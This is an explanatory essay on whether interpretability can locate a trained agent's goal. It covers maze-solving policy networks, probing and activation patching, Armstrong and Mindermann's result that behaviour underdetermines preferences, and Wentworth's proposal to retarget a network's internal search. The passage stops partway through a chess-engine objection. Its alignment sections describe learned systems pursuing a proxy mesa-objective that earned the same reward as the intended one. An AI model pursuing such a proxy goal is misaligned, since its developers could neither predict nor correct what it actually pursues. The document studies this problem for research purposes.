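# Locating goals and world models inside trained neural networks: does structure fix an agent's values?

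## What it means to look for a goal inside a network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture, into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern the arithmetic, adjusting them, often millions at a time, until the outputs score well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. Interpretability is the effort to find out what they learn.

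Some networks control agents, which are systems that observe their surroundings and act on them. Researchers would particularly like to find an agent's goal, because they could then better predict what it would do in untested situations and might be able to change the goal by editing the network. But first they need to establish what would count as finding a goal.

### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

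A simulated mouse in a maze heads for the cheese wherever it lies. The everyday explanation is that the mouse has beliefs, a goal and a planner. It believes that the cheese is at the end of the left corridor and that the corridor is open. Its goal is to reach the cheese. Its planner is whatever turns beliefs and goals into actions, including any biases or errors. A division of an agent into beliefs, goals and a planner that together produce its behaviour is called a decomposition.

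Psychologists explain real animals in much the same terms. *The Mixed Instrumental Controller*, a paper on how animals choose, describes a thirsty rat in a T-shaped maze that goes left because it wants water and expects to find it there. A rat that has gone left for water often enough may instead do so out of habit, and then tends to keep going left even when the water is gone. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes the usual test for telling the two apart. The experimenter trains an animal to work for a food, makes the food unpalatable, and then checks whether the animal keeps working while no food arrives. The animal slows down if it was working for the food but carries on if it was acting from habit.

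*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews an even plainer case from maze experiments. A rat always starts from the north arm of a plus-shaped maze and always finds food in the west arm. It may have learned to go to a place or to turn right, and its behavior during training is the same either way. The experimenter then starts the rat from the south arm. A rat that learned the turn goes right and ends up in the east arm, while a rat that learned the place turns left and reaches the west arm.

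Here a change of circumstances separates two explanations that had fitted equally well, but some pairs of explanations can never be separated this way. Suppose the simulated mouse hates cheese and has a planner that reliably picks the worst action for whatever goal it receives. It will also head for the cheese in every maze, so no rearrangement of walls and cheese will distinguish it from a mouse that loves cheese and plans well. The example is contrived, but a formal impossibility result extends the point to any behaviour. Researchers look inside the network in the hope that its internal workings will reveal which explanation is right.

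### What the network contains, and how training shapes it

The mouse's network has two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every maze. Activations are intermediate results that the network computes afresh from each picture it receives. It computes them in layers, each from earlier ones. In a convolutional network, a common type for images, a layer's activations form a stack of grids called channels, and positions in a grid often line up with squares on the game board. One channel might have a high number at the square with the cheese and low numbers everywhere else. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a real network of this kind with a layer of 128 channels, each 16 by 16 positions, for a total of 32,768 activations.

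The parts of a decomposition would have to be somewhere among these numbers. Activity that tracks what the mouse is heading for and affects where it goes would be a goal representation. An internal record of the walls and the mouse's position would be a world model, in the sense that it represents the environment's present state. A world model may also include a transition model, which predicts the next state from the present state and an action, such as which square the mouse reaches by moving up from its current one.

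The network finally assigns a probability to each available action, here up, down, left, right or stay. The policy is the mapping from what the mouse observes to these probabilities, usually written π(*a* | *s*) for the probability of action *a* in state *s*. It covers every picture the mouse could receive, including mazes nobody has generated. Two networks with different weights can have the same policy, so the inside of a network might contain evidence that its behaviour does not.

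Reinforcement learning is training by reward. The mouse receives, say, 10 points only for reaching the cheese, and the procedure adjusts the weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes this immediate signal from the value function, which measures long-run performance. If each step of delay shrinks a reward by a tenth and the mouse takes the shortest route, a square one move from the cheese has a value of 10, a square two moves away 9, and a square three moves away 8.1.

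The mouse's goal is distinct from the reward, which is part of the training procedure. Removing the reward after training would not change how the mouse moves. If the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, heading for the cheese and heading for that corner would have earned the same reward, so the reward alone could not determine which the mouse learned to do.

Designers have two broad ways of training such an agent. In model-based reinforcement learning, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, the system first estimates the transitions and rewards from data and then plans with the estimate. A mouse built this way could carry out search: an internal process that generates candidate plans, evaluates them and selects one. Model-free reinforcement learning skips the estimate and learns values or the policy directly. A common method compares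 two successive predictions. If *V*(*s*) is the stored value of the present square, *V*(*s*′) that of the next one, *r* the reward received on the way and γ the discount (0.9 in the example), the error is

*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*).

Suppose the mouse steps from a square with a stored value of 6 to one with a stored value of 9 and receives no reward. The error is 0 + 8.1 − 6 = 2.1, so the procedure raises the first square's value.

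The difference matters when looking for a goal. A model-based design stores knowledge of the maze separately from how much cheese is worth, so changing what cheese is worth immediately changes the plan. A stored value of 8.1 combines the two, since it depends on both how far away the cheese is and how much it is worth. Dolan and Dayan therefore associate model-based control with goal-directed behaviour and model-free control with habit, but treat them as two ends of a spectrum.

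However, "model-free" describes what the designers built, and a model-free network may still develop something like a world model or a search process during training. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) treat whether a particular agent has done so as an open question. They look for signs of a plan in the agent's activations, watch the plan form, and then alter it to see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

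### Four tools for reading and editing a network

Studies of this kind rely on a handful of techniques, which support claims of very different strength.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. To build one for the mouse, a researcher runs the network on several thousand mazes, saves one layer's activations each time, and notes whether the cheese was to the left or the right. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results, and predicts "left" if the total is above zero. High accuracy on new mazes supports the claim that the layer contains information about the cheese's position.

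Even that modest claim needs a comparison, because the cheese was visible in the input picture. Bush and colleagues therefore train baseline probes on the raw observation, to check how much a probe can work out by itself. Barez and colleagues describe another safeguard, which is to train a probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real score. Even if a probe passes both checks, later layers may not use the information, which may be left over from earlier processing. A poor score doesn't show that the information is absent either, since the probe may be too simple to extract it. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) argues more generally that the implications of a successful probe are less obvious than they seem.

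Ablation means removing part of a network to see how its behavior changes. The researcher sets one channel to zero at every step and lets the mouse run. If the mouse now wanders, the network was using that channel, but the channel could have carried the position of the cheese, the position of the walls or some background signal that every later computation needs. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, so Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to substitute the channel's average value.

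If the mouse behaves as before, the damaged component may still matter, because some networks have backup components that take over when the usual ones fail. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups restored about 70 percent of the lost effect, so the damaged component looked much less important than it was. The opposite mistake is to assume that a channel matters because it tracks something recognisable. DeepMind (2018), describing work by Ari Morcos and three colleagues, reported that neurons with highly selective responses were no more important to a network than other neurons.

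Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations on one input with those from another. For example, a researcher can use two mazes with identical walls, one with the cheese on the left and one with it on the right. The researcher runs the network on the left-cheese maze and saves one channel's activations, then runs it on the right-cheese maze and overwrites the same channel with the saved values. If the mouse now goes left, the channel carries information about the cheese and the network uses it. The effect cannot come from a difference in the walls, because they are identical. This control over what varies is the method's main advantage over ablation, but it also means the method misses any part of the network that treats both mazes alike.

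The direction of the swap also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour from those that are necessary to maintain it. Suppose two channels both record the cheese, and either is enough to guide the mouse. Corrupting one channel changes nothing, so neither looks necessary, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. If the mouse instead needs both channels, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one does not repair it. An experiment run in only one direction may therefore miss part of the mechanism.

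A steering vector is a fixed pattern that a researcher adds to the activations to change behaviour. For the mouse, the researcher could average a layer's activations over many mazes with cheese and subtract their average over the same mazes without it, which gives a vector *v*. During a run, the researcher replaces each activation pattern *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength and may be negative. If subtracting the pattern makes the mouse walk past the cheese, the researcher has shown that this intervention can change the behaviour. Barez and colleagues count such a result as evidence of causal influence but warn against treating it as an account of the mechanism, because the added pattern may affect several features at once or work through an unintended route. The mouse might walk past the cheese because it has stopped wanting it or because it has stopped seeing it, and the result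 is consistent with both explanations.

### Four questions for any study

A study that reports a goal inside a network has to answer four questions, and none of the tools answers all of them.

1. *Is there a located part?* The study should name particular activations or weights. "The network wants cheese" describes behaviour, whereas "these channels mark the cheese square" can be checked. The answer may be that the information is spread over many places, with several copies.

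2. *Does the part have the causal role its label implies?* If a channel represents the goal, changing it should change the destination. It should not also make the mouse bump into walls. Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score for this: the size of the effect on the target behaviour, divided by the summed effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If an edit cuts cheese-finding by 60 points and wall-avoidance by 20, the score is 60/(60 + 20), or 0.75.

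3. *Can the part be changed while the rest keeps working?* This property is separability. After an edit to its goal, the mouse should reach the new target by a sensible route, from any starting point, using the knowledge of the maze it already had. Some animals pass a comparable test. Dolan and Dayan recount experiments in which thirsty animals learned to press a lever for either water or a salt solution. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, those that had earned the salt solution pressed more avidly, even with nothing coming out. Their needs had changed, and what they had learned about the lever still served them.

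4. *Is there a rival labelling that fits equally well?* A part can be easy to locate, powerful and separable while its name remains in doubt. A channel that marks the cheese square might hold the belief "the cheese is here" or the goal "go here". In a mouse that always heads for cheese, the same edit would produce the same walk under both names.

An engineer needs positive answers to the first three questions to redirect the mouse. The answer to the fourth determines whether they also show what the mouse wants.

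### Why networks make a good test case

Neuroscientists have worked on similar questions for decades, with much poorer access to the networks they study. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the linear probe is essentially the same technique as multi-voxel pattern analysis, which reads information out of brain scans. Chris Olah, who studies the insides of artificial networks, listed his advantages over a neuroscientist in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as he likes, without noise. He can also read the strength of every connection, whereas even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not show how strongly each connection excites or inhibits.

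Editing is just as easy. Olah mentions an experiment in which Hilton and colleagues removed features from a game-playing network so that it could no longer detect one type of enemy but kept its other skills. Researchers can undo such an edit exactly, and another laboratory can repeat it on the same network. They can't do this with rats, because each animal has different neurons, recording probes can't stay in place indefinitely, and the neurons themselves change over time.

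This access makes the test informative. When two accounts of a rat's goal both fit the results of an experiment, researchers naturally ask for better measurements. If a researcher has every weight of a network, can replay every step, and still finds two decompositions that fit, missing data cannot be the reason. But a researcher can have every weight without understanding them, so one who finds no goal in several million numbers may only have failed to recognise it.

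## Why knowing the whole mechanism may not settle what an agent wants

The mouse that hates cheese and plans badly is an example of a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete account of an agent's behaviour fits every possible goal. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

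In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a person's goal from their behavior. Most methods assume that the person acts optimally, apart from random slips. But people also forget things, plan too few steps ahead and have predictable biases, so the algorithm has to infer the goal and the errors together.

### Five explanations of one walk

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent with two objects. A reward function *R* gives a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation. Here it represents what the agent itself values, not the training reward. A planner *p* takes a reward function and produces a policy, and any false beliefs count among the planner's errors. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the agent if

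*p*(*R*) = π,

where π is the agent's policy, which for simplicity names one definite action in each situation. The observer already knows π completely, and knows how the environment responds to every action, so watching for longer would add nothing.

A mouse in a corridor of three squares shows the problem. The squares are A, B and C from left to right, with cheese on C. From A or B the mouse can step left or right, and the run ends when it reaches the cheese. If it steps left from A, it hits the wall and wastes a move. Its entire policy is to step right from both A and B.

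The obvious explanation is that the mouse wants the cheese and plans ahead. Its reward is 1 for the step from B onto C and 0 for everything else. Its planner shrinks a reward by a tenth for each step of delay and picks the action with the highest total. From A, going right is worth 0.9 and going left 0.81. From B, going right is worth 1 and going left 0.81. The planner therefore chooses right both times, but so do four others:

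| Pair | How the planner chooses | Reward at A (left, right) | Reward at B (left, right) | What the mouse wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Highest long-run total | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | To reach the cheese |
| Sign-flipped | Lowest long-run total | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | To avoid the cheese |
| Greedy | Highest immediate reward | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | To step right |
| Anti-greedy | Lowest immediate reward | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | To avoid stepping right |
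| Indifferent | Always right, whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Nothing |

The sign-flipped pair produces the original policy because its two minus signs cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), so −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). In the corridor, a mouse at A that seeks the lowest total goes right, because going right gives −0.9 and going left gives −0.81.

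The table could be much longer, because any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the observed policy, since a planner may ignore the reward. For example, the mouse might want to stand on A but be very bad at staying there.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other, milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward is harmless, since the agent still ranks its options in the same order. If the agent is known to act optimally, watching it in enough different environments can resolve other ambiguities. More environments don't help with this ambiguity, because π already specifies what the agent does in all of them.

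If the intended account is right, someone who wants to help the mouse should carry it to the cheese, but if the sign-flipped account is right, they should take the cheese away. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong contrasts this with physics. A theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts would be silly but harmless, because an engineer could calculate with either theory. A commenter there gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and never tries heroin. The person may be drinking coffee by mistake when they would rather give it up, or avoiding heroin by mistake when they would enjoy it. Both accounts can predict the same behaviour, but a machine that acted on the second would offer the person heroin.

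Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to quantify the danger in terms of regret, the difference between the best available result and the helper's result. Whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the evidence leaves it with at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose the helper must choose once between two options, one worth 1 to the agent and the other −1. A wrong choice gives a regret of 2, and a helper who doesn't know which option is which can do no better than toss a coin, for an average regret of 1.

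### Why simplicity does not pick out the intended pair

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (*K*), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a given object.

Any compatible pair already contains the policy, since applying the planner to the reward produces it. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. A short addition also turns the policy into one of the three degenerate pairs, which are the greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent ones. For the indifferent pair the addition amounts to "ignore the reward and do this". For the greedy pair it is "give 1 to whatever the policy does here and 0 to anything else, then take the highest". If *c* is the total length of the additions, then

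*K*(degenerate pair) ≤ *K*(any compatible pair) + *c*.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long, and that it takes at most 100 extra bits to turn the policy into a degenerate planner-reward pair or to turn any compatible pair back into the policy. Every compatible pair then needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100, so the degenerate pairs are within 200 bits of the simplest. The sign-flipped pair is also about as simple as the intended one, because it adds only two minus signs.

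This part is proven, but the proof depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the intended pair, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which the additions are short.

They also conjecture that, for a human being, the intended pair is substantially more complex than the degenerate ones. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. One experiment used the last digits of each person's social security number. A full account of someone's preferences would have to state how much of each price was a mistake, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes the prices but doesn't specify how much of each was a mistake. People disagree about such judgments, both between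 cultures and within them, and may change their own when the questions come in a different order. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument* (2021), Armstrong likewise argues that preferences and biases together contain more information than the full policy does.

A referee for NIPS (2018), which published the paper, thought the draft had assumed this complexity without justifying it. The referee also noted that a large *c* would make the result unimpressive, since a vast number of pairs could lie within *c* of the simplest. The authors' explanation of the assumption convinced the referee, who raised the paper's score.

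The conjecture seems weakest for a simple agent that plans well. The shortest description of a maze-solving policy might be "take the quickest route to the cheese", which would make the intended pair about as simple as the degenerate ones. But simplicity would still give no reason to choose the intended pair over the others, including the sign-flipped pair.

Changing the measure doesn't help much either. Penalizing long running times doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the goal alone, or the planner alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Even if both parts must be equally complex, an explanation can still use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

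### Opening the box

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to consider what an observer who has seen only an agent's behaviour would gain by reading its program. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by losing, having concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

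Examining Alice's program could distinguish two versions of her that produce identical outputs. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* (2018), also by Armstrong, therefore includes direct access to an agent's internal models among the ways to tell such agents apart.

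However, this reading relies on the names of the variables. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong points out that we know only that the number computed from Bob's behaviour rises when he looks confident. If Alice thinks he is a bluffer, a high number could mean that she expects him to have a poor hand, and the same code would then describe an Alice with the opposite goal. A programmer can at least give variables accurate names, but the variables in a trained network have no names.

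Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) extends the problem from behaviour to code by distinguishing three levels of knowledge:

- *Black-box* knowledge is the agent's complete policy.
- *White-box* knowledge is the algorithm, including its modules and how they connect.
- *Structured white-box* knowledge adds tags that explain what the modules do, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

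An observer with complete access to one level still has to infer the next. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, and Armstrong considers simplicity a very effective way to choose among them. Interpretability researchers can skip that step because they have the network's actual weights. But they still have to infer the tags from the algorithm, and he thinks simplicity fails again at that step.

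### Swapped tags and moved boundaries

Armstrong draws an agent as a diagram. Observations flow into a beliefs module and a preferences module, and both feed an action selector. Without the labels, the two modules occupy the same position in the diagram, and the wiring doesn't show which one holds the beliefs and which holds the preferences.

In an example with invented numbers, the mouse stands in the middle of a corridor that may have food at either end. Module X outputs 0.8 for left and 0.4 for right, while module Y outputs 0.3 for left and 0.9 for right. The selector multiplies the two numbers for each side, gets 0.24 for left and 0.36 for right, and sends the mouse right.

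Two interpretations fit exactly the same numbers and connections. If X encodes the beliefs, the mouse thinks food is twice as likely on the left but likes the food on the right three times as much. If Y encodes the beliefs, the mouse prefers the food on the left but goes right because it expects to find food there.

An analyst can also move the boundaries between modules, so that beliefs and preferences only pass the observation along and everything else counts as the action selector. The diagram keeps its shape, but the selector now contains nearly the whole agent. This is almost exactly the indifferent pair, applied to the mechanism. Armstrong notes that this division is also simpler than a sensible one, because the analyst doesn't have to specify where the modules begin and end.

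Expanding the preferences module instead gives the greedy pair. The mouse's network ends by scoring the available moves. An analyst could label everything through that step "preferences", leaving only a tiny selector that picks the move with the highest score. The network's knowledge of walls and routes would then be part of what the mouse wants.

Without rules, an analyst could give a module any tag, such as Armstrong's "Tuna". Requiring the tags to match the expected diagram would exclude "Tuna" but still allow the swapped tags and the oversized selector.

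### Adding assumptions about structure

Armstrong's remedy is to say more about what beliefs and preferences are, by adding what he calls structural assumptions. For example, preferences should change much more slowly than beliefs, so new observations should affect the preferences module less, or at least later. In the corridor example, a researcher could move the food around and watch the two modules. If Y changes each time and X hardly changes, Y is the better candidate for beliefs.

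For humans, he suggests many more assumptions, such as that red faces and shouting indicate anger, or that a sudden change in preferences comes with a personal crisis. Someone has to supply these explicitly, because observation gives at most white-box knowledge, meaning knowledge of the mechanism. Each assumption rules out some labellings, and with enough of them, only something that is clearly a preference could be labelled as one.

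*Anchoring vs taste a model*, which Armstrong posted in 2019, illustrates one such assumption. An agent watches a film and then offers either £1 or £3 for a bar of chocolate. In one case, the film shows a wheel stopping at £0.01 or £100, and the agent offers more after the higher number. In the other, the film reveals whether the bar contains nuts, and the agent offers more if it does. People would call the wheel's effect a bias and the nuts a matter of taste, although the offer changes by the same amount in both cases.

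Inside this agent, a modeller selects the relevant facts and passes them to an assessor, which also sees the film directly and returns a price. The modeller passes on the fact about the nuts but not the number on the wheel. Armstrong assumes that an influence counts as a preference only if the modeller passed it on, so caring about nuts is a preference and caring about the wheel is a bias, as most people would expect. He also describes a second agent that behaves identically but whose modeller passes on the number and leaves out the nuts. For that agent, the same assumption gives the opposite verdict. The internal messages distinguish the two agents' preferences only because the analyst has already decided what passing a message means.

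*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* proposes another test, using poker. The number computed from Bob's behaviour would deserve the label "belief" if experience changed it in the right direction, so that similar behaviour produced a higher number after Bob turned out to have good cards. But a real belief may be a bad one. In a word game, Alice's model of Bob might be so poor that it gets worse with every round. Armstrong thinks it could still count as a model of Bob if it were part of a larger system she used whenever she thought about him.

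Even when an agent has a rich set of internal models, an analyst must still decide how to interpret them. In the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a later post about a non-human Alice, Armstrong says that looking inside an agent gets around the impossibility result if we assume that the better-or-worse judgements in its internal models correspond to its preferences. A critic replies that someone must still decide which models and judgements are the agent's own. For example, a person who imagines what a friend wants represents the friend's preferences in her head without sharing them.

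The slow-change rule is awkward to apply to trained networks. A channel that marks the cheese square changes whenever the cheese moves, so by this rule it looks more like a belief. The lasting preference for cheese would be in the fixed weights that later layers use to turn that channel's activity into moves towards the marked square. A researcher who calls the channel a goal is using a different assumption, perhaps that whatever sets the destination is the goal. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they place the goal in different parts of the network.

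It is an open question how many assumptions would be enough. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few allow an algorithm to learn how people understand one another, divide the brain into plausible modules and isolate the person's preferences. In his pessimistic scenario, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even a large collection of examples can't separate them. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that human values have a rational structure in which some generate others, so a machine could infer a person's unseen values from known ones as well as from behaviour. If that is right, assuming this structure would help greatly in inferring what people value, but a maze-solving network might not have that structure.

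### Are preferences part of the program?

One commenter on *Learning human preferences* questioned whether preferences need to be in the program. A program might have parameters *a*, *b*, *c*, while its preferences are a function *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*, …) that only outside observers compute. Similarly, no single molecule has a temperature, but a thermometer measures a real property of the gas. If preferences are like this, researchers could search every module and find none that contains them.

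A commenter in the discussion largely accepts this, treating preferences as a way for people to interpret the robot, but adds that the concept might still prove to be a natural one after some work on defining it. Armstrong (2019) had already taken a stronger position in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that "agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation someone adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world. He compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer treats something as a rational agent to predict it. The preference stance is used to work out what would satisfy the agent.

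I expect the two views to lead to different findings in a network. If preferences exist only as an onlooker's function, a formula using weights from across the network might predict the mouse's destination in new mazes, while no small group of activations could redirect the mouse. Or a small group of activations might match the destination across many mazes, and later layers might use those activations to choose moves. The network would then itself be computing something close to *f*, which would weaken the objection for that network. Whether researchers would all find the same circuit is a separate experimental question.

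The essay on stances replied to an objection from a forum user called Veedrac. Veedrac granted that simplicity can't separate (*p*, *R*) from (−*p*, −*R*) as formal objects, but suggested it might still separate a real person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who pursues a bad outcome with perfectly inverted competence. Armstrong answers that the first description only seems simpler because evolution has given humans a ready-made ability to empathise with one another. An agent without that ability would find the description more complex.

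Veedrac is right that a component that reversed every score would be visible in the weights, but the sign-flipped account doesn't require one. Without changing any weights, an analyst can take a module whose output is highest at the cheese, call that output "dislike", and describe the rest of the network as seeking what it dislikes. Editing the module would not show which description is correct, because moving the high value to another square would send the mouse there under both. To rule out the sign-flipped account, a researcher has to adopt the convention that an agent wants what it skilfully brings about. That convention is sensible, but it doesn't come from the network.

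### Does a shorter description need a separate goal?

In another objection, a commenter on *Learning human preferences* defends simplicity by comparing two versions of a program, one full of copied code and one made of reusable parts. The version with reusable parts is shorter, and marking the boundaries between them adds very little length. If efficient programs are modular, the simplest description might not be the one with an oversized action selector. The reply is that the division that most shortens a program probably won't be the one that separates preferences from everything else.

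The discussion then gives an example from hockey, where the teams switch ends at the start of the second period. If a description separates what each team wants from how it plays, it only has to swap the goals that the teams are attacking. Without that separation, it would have to describe everyone's play again. Similarly, if the corridor had 100 squares and the cheese moved from one end to the other, the intended reward would need a new target, while the greedy reward would need a new preferred direction at nearly every square.

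Another part of the hockey argument is that an abstraction humans find useful is likely to be useful to an AI. Armstrong responds that this particular division is easy for humans because they already have a theory of mind, an ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. It need not be simple for an agent that lacks one, though he concedes that it might be and says the question is worth investigating empirically.

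I think the hockey example is better evidence that an efficient agent will have a separate goal than that simplicity will identify that goal. The indifferent pair's planner can contain the whole efficient program, so anything that shortens the description of the behaviour also shortens the description of that pair. The earlier inequality therefore applies to modular agents too.

But the example does suggest what to look for in a network. If a mouse has to reach many different targets during training, representing the target in one place and using the same route-finding machinery for all of them would be efficient. A mouse that always finds cheese in the same corner has less to gain from this. The commenter's view would gain support if one small edit to the target redirected the mouse. The opposing view would gain support if the network had clear modules that divided the work differently.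 For example, each module might handle one region of the maze and mix target with route, so that no edit could change the destination without damaging navigation.

Such an experiment can help distinguish the intended pair from the greedy pair, which watching the mouse cannot do. The two pairs agree on every move of the unedited mouse, but they suggest different edits. If the mouse merely likes certain moves, a researcher would have to change its preference at many squares to redirect it. If a single local change redirects the whole route, the greedy account describes the mechanism poorly, however well it fits the behaviour.

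## The proposal to find a network's search process and change its target

If one small edit could redirect a mouse across a whole maze, a similar edit might give a more capable system a better goal. John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, argued for this strategy, which he called "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He had noticed that people who proposed complicated training schemes for safe AI often added that good interpretability tools would make the schemes work better. He argued that with such tools, developers could instead find the part of the network that searches for plans and point it at the goal they wanted.

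### Two assumptions and three steps

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. Outer alignment means choosing a target that would be good if the system pursued it. Inner alignment means getting the system to pursue that target rather than something else that earned the same reward during training. Inner alignment fails, for example, if a mouse learns to head for the corner instead of the cheese.

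Wentworth first assumes that the network has an internal concept of the target. He relies on some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds trained in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. His example in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) is a gas. Collisions quickly amplify any uncertainty about individual molecules, so the only facts that remain useful for predicting the gas are its total energy, volume and number of molecules, whether the predictor is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. Nobody has a comparable derivation for a concept like "what the user intends".

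His second assumption is that training has produced a mesa-optimizer, a term introduced by Hubinger and colleagues. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that is itself an optimizer, and its internal objective is called the mesa-objective. A mouse that compared routes and picked the one with the best internal score would be a mesa-optimizer, even if the score measured closeness to the corner instead of the cheese, but a mouse that relied on a large collection of habits would not be, however reliably it reached the cheese.

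Wentworth also needs the search to be general-purpose, so that it can work on whatever goal it receives. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Find the internal concept that corresponds to the desired target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Write the concept into the search's input, in place of the old target.

This would solve inner alignment completely, because the developers would set the mesa-objective themselves. They would still have to choose the right target.

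The proposal implies that the network has a goal slot, meaning some activations or weights that hold the current target, and a search that works the same way whatever the slot holds. The network should also have concepts in a format that the slot can accept. Under this strong form of separability, damage to the search should make the system worse at every target. Mini and colleagues later redirected a maze-solving mouse by changing a single activation, but such an edit could also work in a network that does no searching.

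Wentworth lists several complications in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Developers would probably have to build the target out of the network's concepts, since the network is unlikely to contain it already. They would also have to repeat the edit throughout training, starting when the search was only partly formed, or a misaligned system might emerge before they edited it. Some targets may be much easier to express than others, and he guesses that "user intention" is more likely to work than "human values". He doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

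Either assumption could fail. Wentworth replies that this would also undermine many rival schemes, and that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous. The second reply holds only if dangerous intelligence requires that kind of search, which his critics dispute.

### What Wentworth means by search

The simplest kind of search lists every plan and scores each one. A mouse choosing among four moves at each of 20 steps would have to score 4²⁰ plans, or about a trillion.

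A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, usually does far less work. It repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest value of

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *n* is the square the route has reached, *g*(*n*) is the number of moves so far, and *h*(*n*) estimates how many remain. The estimate is a heuristic, a shortcut that tells the search where to look first.

A program can generate heuristics automatically by relaxation, which means ignoring one of the problem's constraints. If the mouse could walk through walls, the number of moves left would be

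*h*(*n*) = |*x*ₙ − *x*ₜ| + |*y*ₙ − *y*ₜ|,

where *t* is the target square. Cheese three squares to the right and four squares up would be seven moves away. The real route can't be shorter than that, so seven is a useful first estimate. If the cheese moves, the program only has to replace *x*ₜ and *y*ₜ. Wentworth uses a version of this example, with straight-line distance, to argue that heuristics often depend on the environment but not on the goal.

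In a follow-up essay on general-purpose search, he observes that people solving hard problems spend much more time thinking about subproblems than listing and evaluating actions. He expects a capable trained network's search to work the same way, generating its own heuristics and subgoals and calling itself to solve each subgoal, rather than running A* itself. To leave a building, for example, the system might search for a way through a locked door, and then for the key to open it. Developers would retarget only the outermost call, "leave the building", and let the search keep setting its own subgoals.

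This recursion is also one reason he expects training to produce a general-purpose search. A system that keeps meeting new subproblems can't have a dedicated mechanism for each, so it benefits from a process that accepts any of them as input. Wentworth sees the same ability in people. He lists tasks a colleague had handled in the past couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. No one evolved to do those tasks specifically. Another commenter adds that hard problems with few worked examples require deliberate experiments, and that general planning looks like a good way to choose those experiments.

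These arguments show that general search would be useful, but not that a given training run will produce it. Search may also be hard to recognise. *Searching for Search* (2022) starts from the definition of an optimizer above and concludes that we don't really know what "search" is, because the range of possible algorithms is much wider than the familiar examples. A researcher who looked only for a list of candidate routes could miss a search that works backwards from the target or divides the maze into regions.

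### Retargeting a chess engine

Mark Xu objects that the fastest search for one goal will be full of shortcuts that work only for that goal. His example is Stockfish, a chess program that combines a search through possible moves with specialised heuristics for winning. Suppose someone wants to change its target from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible. Xu's own version of the new target is the maximum number of pawns a player ever has, but that is always eight, because every player starts with eight and can't gain more.

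An invented example shows how much could be lost. If each position offers 30 legal moves, looking ten moves ahead means examining 30¹⁰ sequences, or about 590 trillion. If a heuristic picks out the three most promising moves in each position, only 3¹⁰ sequences remain, or 59,049, which is ten billion times fewer.

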